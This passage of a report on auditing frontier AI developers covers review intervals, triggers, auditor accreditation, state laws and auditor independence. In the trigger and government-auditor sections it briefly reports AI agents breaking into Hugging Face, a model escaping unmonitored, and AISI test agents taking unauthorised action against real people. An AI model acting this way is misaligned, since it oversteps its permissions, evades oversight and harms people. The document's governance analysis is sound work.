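This has no simple solution, but a computer can find the minimum. With a doubling time of four months, the best interval for the slow-changing product falls from 11 months to about six, while the best interval for the fast-changing product falls only from 45 days to 39. Capability growth is therefore mainly a reason to avoid yearly reviews rather than to make frequent reviews more frequent.

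If AI speeds up AI research, the intervals between assessments would have to become shorter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates ordinary progress with a ninefold yearly increase in "effective scaleup", which combines more computing with better algorithms, and a doubled rate of progress with an 81-fold increase. Neither figure is a measurement. At the doubled rate, effective scale would grow ninefold in six months instead of threefold, so a half-yearly review would have to cover as much change as a yearly one did before.

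### Intervals that developers and standards use

Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes models and safeguards as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A model deployed just after that date could therefore be in use for up to seven months before a report covers it.

Off-cycle analyses partly fill this gap. Anthropic publishes one when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any it has analysed. It also has to publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

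Outside reviews of risk reports can lag well behind the models they cover. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on November 5 but assessed Anthropic's models as of July 15, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A delay of almost four months limits how useful such a warning is to people outside the company.

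OpenAI has made similar commitments under EU rules, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It considers at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. It formally assesses its Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year. These intervals match those in the EU's Code of Practice, so OpenAI probably took them from there rather than from its own estimate of how fast the risk changes.

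In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A rule based on compute brings the next review forward when development speeds up, but outsiders cannot tell when a review is due unless they can see the company's compute records. The 2024 framework is not evidence of the company's practice in 2026.

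AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, uses quarterly retesting. Its certificate reflects a yearly audit, so a customer should also ask for the latest quarterly results. The certificate covers a particular agent, not the company that trained the underlying model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an examination in which accountants check a service company's controls. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest, though she also warns that better methods cannot guarantee credible results.

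| Source of the interval | Regular schedule | What can prompt an earlier review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months; outside check of procedures about once a year | A significantly more capable public model; a significantly riskier internal one |
| OpenAI, as Blockport describes it | Reports reconsidered at least every 6 months; framework assessed at least once a year | Further training that changes capabilities; riskier integrations |
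| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | A sixfold increase in effective computing |
| AIUC-1 | Yearly audit with quarterly retests | — |

The formula also gives the level of harm that would justify a given interval. If a review costs $450,000, a six-month interval is best when Lh is $3.6 million, for example with four risky changes a year that each do harm at a rate of $900,000 a year. A three-month interval is best when Lh is $14.4 million. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, $3.6 million seems low. A six-month interval is therefore hard to defend as the only safeguard, although it may be reasonable if event-triggered reviews catch most risky changes first.

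### Which changes should trigger a review

A developer could avoid the waiting time by commissioning a full review before every change. In the fast-changing example, the best calendar schedule costs $7.3 million a year in reviews and harm combined, enough to pay for about 16 full reviews. Reviewing every change is therefore cheaper if the developer makes no more than about 16 changes a year, assuming that the reviews find every problem and do not delay useful products. But a large developer may adjust instructions, filters and tools far more often, so it needs a way to decide which changes need a full review.

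Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditors have not agreed on materiality thresholds, such as how much a model's capabilities must change before it needs recertification. Financial auditors already have thresholds for how large an error must be to count as material. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about planned changes in advance, but they warn auditors not to overreact to minor ones.

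One workable arrangement would be to run a short automated check after every change and reserve human reviews for events like these:

| Event | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| A new model, or training that clearly raises test scores | Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards |
| New tools, permissions or internet access | What the same model can now do, and whether monitoring covers it |
| A weaker filter, or more people with unfiltered access | Protection against misuse |
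| A serious incident or near miss | Monitoring, and other systems with the same weakness |
| A newly published way around safeguards | The affected safeguards, even if the developer has changed nothing |
| A change to the company's risk thresholds | Recent decisions that relied on the old thresholds |

In 2026, OpenAI staff noticed the first warning signs more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. A rule that treated near misses like these as a trigger would have started a reassessment while there was still time to prevent the attack.

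Triggers based on capability are riskier because they depend on the developer's estimate of what a model can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated the model. Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models has a similar weakness, since the 30 days start when the company determines that a model is riskier, not when staff begin to use it.

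Observable facts, such as whether a model can run code or reach the internet, make more reliable triggers because a company can check them without estimating the model's abilities. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires the company's Risk Reports to cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Such rules will sometimes trigger reviews of harmless models, but that is usually a less serious mistake than missing a dangerous one.

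### When a conclusion should expire

An audit conclusion can expire on a fixed date or when one of its conditions no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues call the second arrangement live certification. The certificate would specify the model version, the safety settings, how customers access the model, and which changes would be material. After a material change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. Information security and aviation already have versions of this. For example, an aviation company has to seek an amended certificate if a change in its activities means it no longer meets the requirements. But AI developers change their products much more often, and the effects can be subtle or gradual.

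It would make sense for an audit's conclusion to expire on a set date or when one of a list of specified changes occurs, whichever comes first. The list covers changes the auditor foresaw, and the date limits the damage from those nobody foresaw. If an auditor decided that a conclusion about the best models should not outlast a doubling of their capabilities, METR's 2025 estimates would suggest a limit of four to seven months.

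Different findings in the same report should expire separately. A finding that a model can exploit a certain kind of software flaw remains true as long as the weights are the same. If three weeks of testing produced no sign that the model can plan a whole attack, that result could become misleading within days, even if the developer changes nothing, because someone may publish a better way to prompt the model. A finding that the board reviews every release holds until the company changes its procedures.

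Auditors need to make clear that an expired conclusion is one nobody has recently confirmed, and doesn't imply that the model has become dangerous, because safety improvements can also break the conditions a conclusion depends on. If a developer strengthens a filter and immediately loses its certificate, it has a reason to delay the improvement until the next scheduled audit. A quick confirmation test for changes meant to reduce risk would avoid this problem.

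### Do frequent audits become shallow?

Anthropic's experience suggests that reassessments can be scheduled too often. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had let staff improve their elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. This is one company's explanation of its own missed deadline, but the problem is plausible. A rushed test that underestimates a model may be worse than no test if people rely on the result.

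The formula for imperfect reviews shows how much depth is worth giving up. With the best interval for each kind of review, the total yearly cost is

C = 2√(cLh(1/q − 1/2))

The inner bracket equals 1/2 for a review that finds every problem and 3/2 for one that finds half of them. The less thorough review is therefore better only if it costs less than a third as much. At half the price, it would raise the total cost for the fast-changing product from $7.3 million to $9 million, even if the developer commissioned one every 18 days. This comparison assumes that a later review could find what an earlier one missed, which is unlikely if every review is too short to test for certain problems.

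Automation can reduce the cost of routine checks without making expert investigations less thorough. OpenAI has built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent model updates, and still runs deeper investigations led by experts. This works best if automated test results can also trigger an expert investigation ahead of schedule. Otherwise, a model could change substantially and still pass tests that no longer measure anything important.

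Evaluators who remain inside a company could also reduce the cost of each review, because they would not have to relearn its systems each time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its pilot assessors. If this familiarity cut the cost of a review by three quarters without making it less thorough, the best interval for the fast-changing product would halve to about 22 days. The evaluators would still need fixed dates for publishing their conclusions, since customers and regulators cannot use unpublished findings.

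## Competence and accreditation of auditors

In December 2026, nobody in the United States needed a licence to audit a frontier developer. OpenAI itself chose the four assessors for its pilot, and the White House accord let its signatories choose their own external auditors.

### Who does the work now

Government institutes are best at tests that need classified knowledge or a large team of specialists. AISI gives priority to the misuse of chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, to systems that act on their own, and to AI's effects on people, such as how far it can manipulate their beliefs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also tested models before release. Both mainly study what models can do and how well safeguards hold up. They have much less practice at checking whether a company followed its own rules, which is the main subject of the Illinois audit.

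Outside the developers, specialist evaluators probably have the most hands-on experience with frontier models. Most have a speciality, such as scheming (Apollo Research), biology (SecureBio) or cyberattacks (Irregular). Transluce builds tools for understanding how AI systems behave.

Not all of these organisations consider themselves auditors. A forum post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, quotes METR as saying that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude and that its top priority was the science of evaluation, which other auditors could use. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* points out that AVERI, the non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier audits, does not perform audits itself.

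Accounting firms and security assessors know how to sample records, test whether a control works, and write a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Many also have far more staff than any specialist evaluator. But an accountant who sees a low score on a hacking test may not be able to tell whether the model is weak or the testers gave it poor tools. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, says an audit needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

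### The skills a full audit needs

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Experience of auditing ordinary software is not enough. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's SB 813, notes that a model can produce different outputs from the same input and that evaluators often cannot see how it reached its answer. An auditor therefore needs enough statistics to decide how many times to repeat a test, and enough technical knowledge to say what can be proved with a given level of access.

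| Part of the audit | Skills needed | Who is likely to have them |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Elicitation, statistics, biology, hacking | AISI, CAISI, METR, SecureBio, Irregular |
| Tendencies such as deception | Experiment design, study of model internals | Apollo Research, Transluce, METR |
| Protection of weights and internal systems | Penetration testing, hardware security | Security firms |
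| Records of computing use | Knowledge of data centres and training runs | Mostly the developers themselves |
| Release decisions and internal controls | Sampling, interviewing, weighing of evidence | Accounting and assurance firms |
| Compliance with statutes | Law | Law firms, some accounting firms |

Few organizations have all these skills because, until recently, no job required them together. Financial auditors do not need to break into simulated networks, and researchers can publish excellent benchmarks without interviewing board members. Evaluators also compete with developers for staff, and developers can usually pay more.

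### A lead auditor and subcontractors

Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without enough expertise use subcontractors or form consortia. Accountants already have rules for dividing such work. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits, recommends using the structure of ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. The standard distinguishes five roles. In an Illinois audit, the developer would be both the responsible party, whose conduct is being audited, and the engaging party, which commissions the work. The measurer, who compares that conduct with the criteria, could be the developer's own staff. The auditor would be the practitioner, who gives the conclusion, and the state and the public would be the intended users.

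A lead auditor might organise the work like this:

1. Break the developer's safety framework into claims that someone can check.
2. Assign each claim to a team with the right skills, for example biological safeguards to SecureBio and access controls to a security firm.
3. Have each team report its evidence, what it could not examine and how confident it is.
4. Look for risks that fall between the teams.
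5. Write the overall conclusion and sign it.

The fourth step is the hardest to delegate. Anthropic's filters were switched off on its contractor platforms. A biology team testing the public product would have missed this, and a security team could have missed it too while confirming that only approved contractors had accounts. To catch it, someone had to list every system that ran a model and check whether the filters covered each one.

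Dividing the work also reduces the confidence that the whole report deserves. Suppose that five teams each have a 95% chance of reaching the right conclusion about their part, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A lead auditor who passed on the teams' 95% as the confidence in the overall result would be overstating it.

Under ISAE 3000, relying on an outside expert does not reduce the practitioner's responsibility for the conclusion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which compares several states' proposals, describes a similar approach in Illinois, where the report must list everyone involved in the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature certifying the results. The lead auditor therefore has to understand each specialism well enough to challenge its specialists.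 It is probably easier for an accounting firm to hire a few experienced evaluators for this purpose than for a small research group to build an accounting firm's procedures.

In a consortium, several organisations could share responsibility for an audit, so none would have to vouch for work it does not understand. But if the audit missed something serious, each member could blame another.

### A standard written by evaluators

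The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, released a standard called AEF-1 at its launch in San Diego (Transluce, *AI Evaluator Forum*). AEF-1 sets minimum conditions of access, independence and transparency for outside evaluations. Evaluators can use it when negotiating with developers, and readers can check reports against it.

AEF-1 mainly concerns how an evaluation is set up, so a team could meet its conditions and still do a poor job of eliciting a model's capabilities. Following it also doesn't make an auditor accredited, which requires an authoritative body to examine the auditor and formally recognise its competence and impartiality. The advantage of AEF-1 is that evaluators can adopt it immediately and revise it without waiting for a legislature.

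### Accreditation under ISO rules

Laboratories and certifiers in many industries already get accreditation under standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The applicant first chooses a scope, which is the kinds of test or audit it wants accreditation for. A national accreditation body then reviews its procedures, interviews its staff and watches them do real work. If the applicant passes, the body accredits it for that scope only and rechecks it periodically.

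Two branches of this system are relevant to frontier AI. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, which must show that their methods are valid and their results reliable. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify a company's management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has suitable processes for managing its AI risks, not that a particular model is below a danger threshold.

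The laboratory standard is closer to what capability testers do, but it works best when a method stays useful for years. Cyber tests like AISI's are becoming too easy much faster than that. Accreditation bodies can grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change its methods without reapplying. That would suit frontier testing, but the accreditation would then give less assurance about the particular test behind a result.

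### California's register and designations

California's governor signed two laws about auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates an optional designation for expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register. Neither law requires any developer to have an audit.

SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical expertise on staff, and is independent. A designated organisation reports every year on its methods and any changes to them. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office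 of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but it sets no date for the first designation.

An earlier version of the bill would have given the job to a new seven-member commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for healthcare, finance, cybersecurity and everything else that uses AI. The final law instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the systems best, but they will also help write the criteria for their employers' future auditors.

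AB 1405, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to open a public register by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An auditor registers by supplying its contact details, any accreditations, the state laws it audits against, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The people it assigns to an audit must collectively have the necessary skills. Its reports must describe any important gaps in its evidence or access.

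Under the two laws, auditors must register, but only designation, which is optional, involves an examination of competence. Transparency Coalition therefore goes too far in describing the laws together as a licensing process. The agency could make registration more demanding later, because it can adopt further professional standards for registered auditors.

The register may also leave out much of the work that specialist evaluators do. A covered audit is one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Checking whether a company followed its published safety framework probably counts, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. Testing whether a model can break into a network probably does not count unless it is part of such a check. The act does not mention subcontractors, so it is unclear whether a biology laboratory that runs one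 test for a lead auditor would have to register.

Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards automatically satisfy AB 1405's rules on competence, independence and report contents. Those standards require competence, but they were not written with frontier models in mind. An accounting firm can therefore comply with the act more easily than a group of machine-learning researchers, although the researchers may be better at the technical part of the audit.

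The dates do not fit together well. The companies in the White House accord are due to have auditors a year before California must publish its criteria. Illinois begins to require audits on the day those criteria are due, and the register may open a year after that. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but there is not yet much agreement about what these are for frontier models.

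### Virginia's study

As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let verification organisations apply for a licence from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Legislators turned the bill into a study before passing it.

Under the enacted text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), a legislative commission on technology must assess whether the state should develop a framework for these organisations. The commission must consider the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, existing standards, other states' practices and the cost. It has to examine licensing only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due on November 1, 2026. Legislators gave it $25,000, which is less than a tenth of the estimated cost of the cheapest frontier audit.

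If the commission does examine licensing, it must also consider whether the information technology agency could run the scheme, because a licence is informative only to the extent that the licensing body can recognise a good auditor. In October, a state watchdog found that the agency was falling short in its oversight of AI, with problems including unclear rules and a lack of guidance on assessing risk (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is 'falling short' in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*).

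### What the White House accord leaves open

The accord does not cover auditors' qualifications. Desai calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and customers would not know which to trust. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosed methods and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Schellman already provides accredited AI assurance, so such rules would help it against competitors without accreditation. Her description of the gap is nevertheless accurate and can be checked against the accord's text.

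### Licensing or open entry

The case for licensing is that people who rely on audits cannot easily judge them. Much of the evidence is confidential, so careless and careful audits may produce similar public summaries. A developer can also look for an undemanding auditor. Business groups that opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 argued that auditors should have recognised credentials and face consequences for misconduct, and called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent".

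If few organisations can do the work, strict licensing could leave developers with nobody to hire, or with one or two firms that can charge what they like. Regulators would also have to set entry requirements before anyone knows which audit methods work best. They might choose requirements that are easy to document, such as written procedures and years in business, which would favour large accounting firms over new research groups. BSA, a software industry association, argues that California is moving before the necessary infrastructure exists, according to MLex (2026).

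Even a simple register of auditors can be expensive. The agency that will run California's register estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If fees had to cover $5 million, each auditor would pay $250,000 a year if 20 registered, or $25,000 if 200 did. A large accounting firm could afford either fee, but the higher one would be close to the whole price of a small frontier audit. AB 1405 limits fees to the reasonable cost of running the system, and legislators could keep them lower with other funding.

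A licence does not guarantee good work. Arthur Andersen was a licensed accounting firm when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001.

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in the form of an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. A biology laboratory could then gain recognition for biological tests without learning corporate governance, while lead auditors would have to meet broader requirements. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that governments explore licensing and fund new evaluators, but the bill it circulated later that year would not have required a licence.

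Whatever tiers are used, it would make sense to test auditors on practical work. An accreditation body could set exercises like the experiment in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. If candidates had to find at least eight of ten equally hard planted problems, one with a 90% chance of finding each problem would pass about 93% of the time, and one with a 50% chance about 5% of the time. New groups could compete with established firms on equal terms. However, the body would need fresh exercises every time, and the results would not show how well candidates find problems the examiners had not imagined.

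Open entry seems reasonable for research and ordinary capability testing, where additional testers improve the chances of finding a problem and a poor test does limited harm. The argument for compulsory accreditation is stronger when the law requires an audit and the public relies on the auditor's signature. Provisional accreditation in the first few years would reduce the risk of a shortage of auditors.

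A national system would also spare auditors from having to qualify separately in each state. OpenAI prefers federal rules on assessors' qualifications, according to a blog post by its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, reported by MLex. Under a draft of the Great American AI Act, CAISI would set qualifications for verification organisations and license them, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year.

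### Should governments do the audits themselves?

A public auditor would not depend on fees from the companies it examines, and a developer could not replace it with a more lenient one. Governments can also use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that they would not share with a private firm. They can give every company the same test, which makes models easier to compare. Developers and private evaluators find such comparisons harder because each developer runs its own tests in its own way. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began in 2026, which tests models on data kept out of their training and publishes the results.

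Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because they do not want to rely entirely on governments to have enough expertise, staff and agility. Public salaries make it hard to hire people whom developers also want. A government may also have reasons to be lenient, for example if its armed forces use a model or it sees the developer as a national champion. A new administration could cut the auditor's budget or change its priorities. Public bodies are not always more open than private ones, since the White House has kept its framework for testing models secret. Government testers can also make serious mistakes, as when AISI's agents took unauthorised action against real people during its own tests.

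Amodei compares the regulation he wants to aircraft regulation. He proposes that qualified third parties test the most powerful models and that the government be able to block a release. This would separate the testing from the legal power, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows how such an arrangement can fail. A regulator that delegates most of the checking still needs enough experts of its own to notice when the checks are poor.

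Governments should probably keep the tests that depend on secrets, set the requirements for private auditors and repeat some of the auditors' work, while private teams do most of the examination inside companies. Government institutes seem to expect a mixed system. AISI, CAISI and their counterparts belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, including the EU and Japan. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. If these governments agreed on common methods, they could accept one another's results, and a developer would not have to put the same model through a separate test for each country in the weeks before release.

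## Independence and payment of auditors

A well-qualified auditor can still produce a misleading report. In most outside assessments of frontier models, the developer chooses the auditor, agrees on the scope and decides what the auditor may see. The developer often pays the fee and may later hire the auditor's staff. Desai points out that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without saying what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

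### How pressure reaches an honest auditor

Choosing the auditor can bias the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose that five auditors would judge a borderline model independently, and that each has a 20% chance of finding its risk acceptable. If the developer can learn their views in preliminary talks, the chance that at least one of them is favourable is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The developer can then hire that auditor. Nobody has lied, but the chance of a favourable report has risen from 20% to 67%.

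A developer can also get a favourable report by agreeing a scope that leaves out its worst risks. Desai also warns about firms that review controls they helped to design, since criticising the controls would mean criticising their own work.

An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy. Perhaps without realizing it, the auditor may accept the developer's explanation of an odd result a little sooner than it would accept one from a company that was not paying it.

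The prospect of a job can have the same effect on an individual. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which links to METR's disclosures, reports that one of the evaluators behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the relevant question on the AEF-1 checklist, because the question covers only staff who simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. It also misses people who have just left those companies. Bak-Coleman notes that a former OpenAI employee contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention this.

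### Equity and future access

An auditor who owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest even if they charge a fixed fee or no fee. An auditor with $500,000 of stock, for example, would lose $50,000 if a critical report lowered the share price by 10%.

An auditor that owns shares in a developer's competitor may gain from harsh findings. A competitor may also invest in an auditor, as Anthropic did in April 2025 with Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four pilot assessors. Bak-Coleman explains that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement because of it. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, so an organisation that takes no money from developers may still rely on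 people whose wealth depends on those developers.

The need for future access can also compromise the independence of evaluators who have no fees or shares at stake. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free model access. Much of its work would be impossible without access to unreleased models and internal records.

If a developer invites an evaluator back with probability p after each assessment, the evaluator can expect p/(1 − p) further assessments. If p is 90% for an evaluator who always writes mild reports and 60% for one who always writes harsh ones, the first can expect nine more assessments and the second only 1.5. An evaluator who cares about safety could sincerely conclude that nine slightly soft reports do more good than one or two frank ones. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected some of its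 decisions about what to publish.

METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that the organization was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Her examples included free model access and METR's willingness at the time to take donations, within limits, from individual employees of AI companies. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

Publicly funded auditors still depend on developers for access to their models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing by Britain's publicly funded institute.

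### The experiment in Gujarat

The best direct evidence on auditors' incentives comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator.

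The system already required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

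The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The control group kept the existing system. For the other group, they changed several things at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
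- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the same colleges repeated readings at some control plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The colleges found that 29% of the control group's audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal standard. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably look less suspicious than very low ones.

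Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, which implies a rate of about 6%. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the control group. The dirtiest plants had improved the most, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

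Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so the new system did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors. Better incentives overcame most of the bias in Gujarat, which is encouraging because earlier research by Bazerman and others, cited by Duflo and colleagues, suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

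### What carries over to frontier AI

Auditors of frontier AI models have the same basic conflict of interest, because the company they examine usually chooses them. The experiment suggests that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence may achieve little as long as companies choose their own auditors. It also suggests that changing the incentives can improve the work of existing auditors, which matters because the field has so few.

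The 29% figure from Gujarat does not apply to audits of frontier models. Some auditors in Gujarat sold reports for less than the measurements would have cost, and there is no evidence that frontier evaluators invent results. If frontier evaluators are biased, the bias is more likely to affect what they choose to test and how they word their doubts.

A chimney's emissions are also much easier to re-check than an AI model. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and both teams used the same equipment in the same place. Two competent AI evaluators can get different results because one is better at eliciting a model's capabilities, so a disagreement does not show that either was biased. The developer may also have changed the model between the two tests.

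The small number of audits also makes random re-checks harder. With six developers and one full audit each a year, re-checking 20% of audits would mean about one a year. Re-checking individual claims would be more practical. If a report contained 50 checkable claims and 29% were false, a second team that checked ten at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one false claim, provided it recognised every false claim it checked.

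Random assignment would also be less random with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If only four organisations could audit a frontier developer, and two of them had financial ties to it or a competitor, the draw would be between the other two. Each auditor would soon be assigned the same developers again. But even in a small market, the developer could not dismiss an auditor for a harsh report.

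Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. They tested the changes as a single package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, although other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped separately. A reform that copied only the central pool might do much less, because without re-checks a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor.

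### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

Disclosure is the cheapest of these options and the quickest to introduce, but readers learn only that a conflict exists, not how much it changed the report. The disclosures also have to cover the right relationships. Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with the journal PNAS, which counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and add job offers without becoming much harder to comply with.

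Some conflicts call for more than disclosure. According to Bak-Coleman, a member of a panel that writes American heart disease guidelines who has a relevant company tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. An audit team could similarly let a former employee explain how the developer's systems work while others write the conclusions. Someone discussing a job with the developer should probably leave the team, because they could gain from a mild report.

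In a field this small, a long cooling-off period, such as a ban on assigning anyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years, would exclude many of the people who best understand how developers train models. Evaluators would lose less expertise if developers were instead barred from hiring members of an audit team for a year or two after the audit. This might still deter some recruits, who would be giving up the chance of a much better-paid job.

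Personal ties are even harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces further links among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. For example, a former chief operating officer of METR who sits on its board was also a founding adviser to Transluce. METR and Transluce are both now assessing OpenAI, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams.

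Bak-Coleman also objects that many of these organisations grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors often worry about AI catastrophes. This funding could bias evaluators towards alarming conclusions, while friendships with developers' staff could bias them towards reassuring ones. These biases would not necessarily cancel out.

### Limits on revenue from one client

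Another remedy is to limit how much of an auditor's income can come from a single client. Rules for financial auditors use thresholds of around 10% or 15%. If no client may provide more than a share r of an auditor's income, n clients can provide at most nr, so at least 1 − nr must come from elsewhere.

| Frontier clients, all paying the same | Share from each with no other income | Other income needed for a 15% limit | Other income needed for a 10% limit |
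|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% of the total | 80% of the total |
| 3 | 33% | 55% | 70% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 17% | 10% | 40% |

An auditor that works only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to meet the 15% limit, and ten to meet the 10% limit. There may not be that many developers to audit. Competition among auditors makes this worse. If three auditors divided six developers equally, each would have two clients and get half its income from each.

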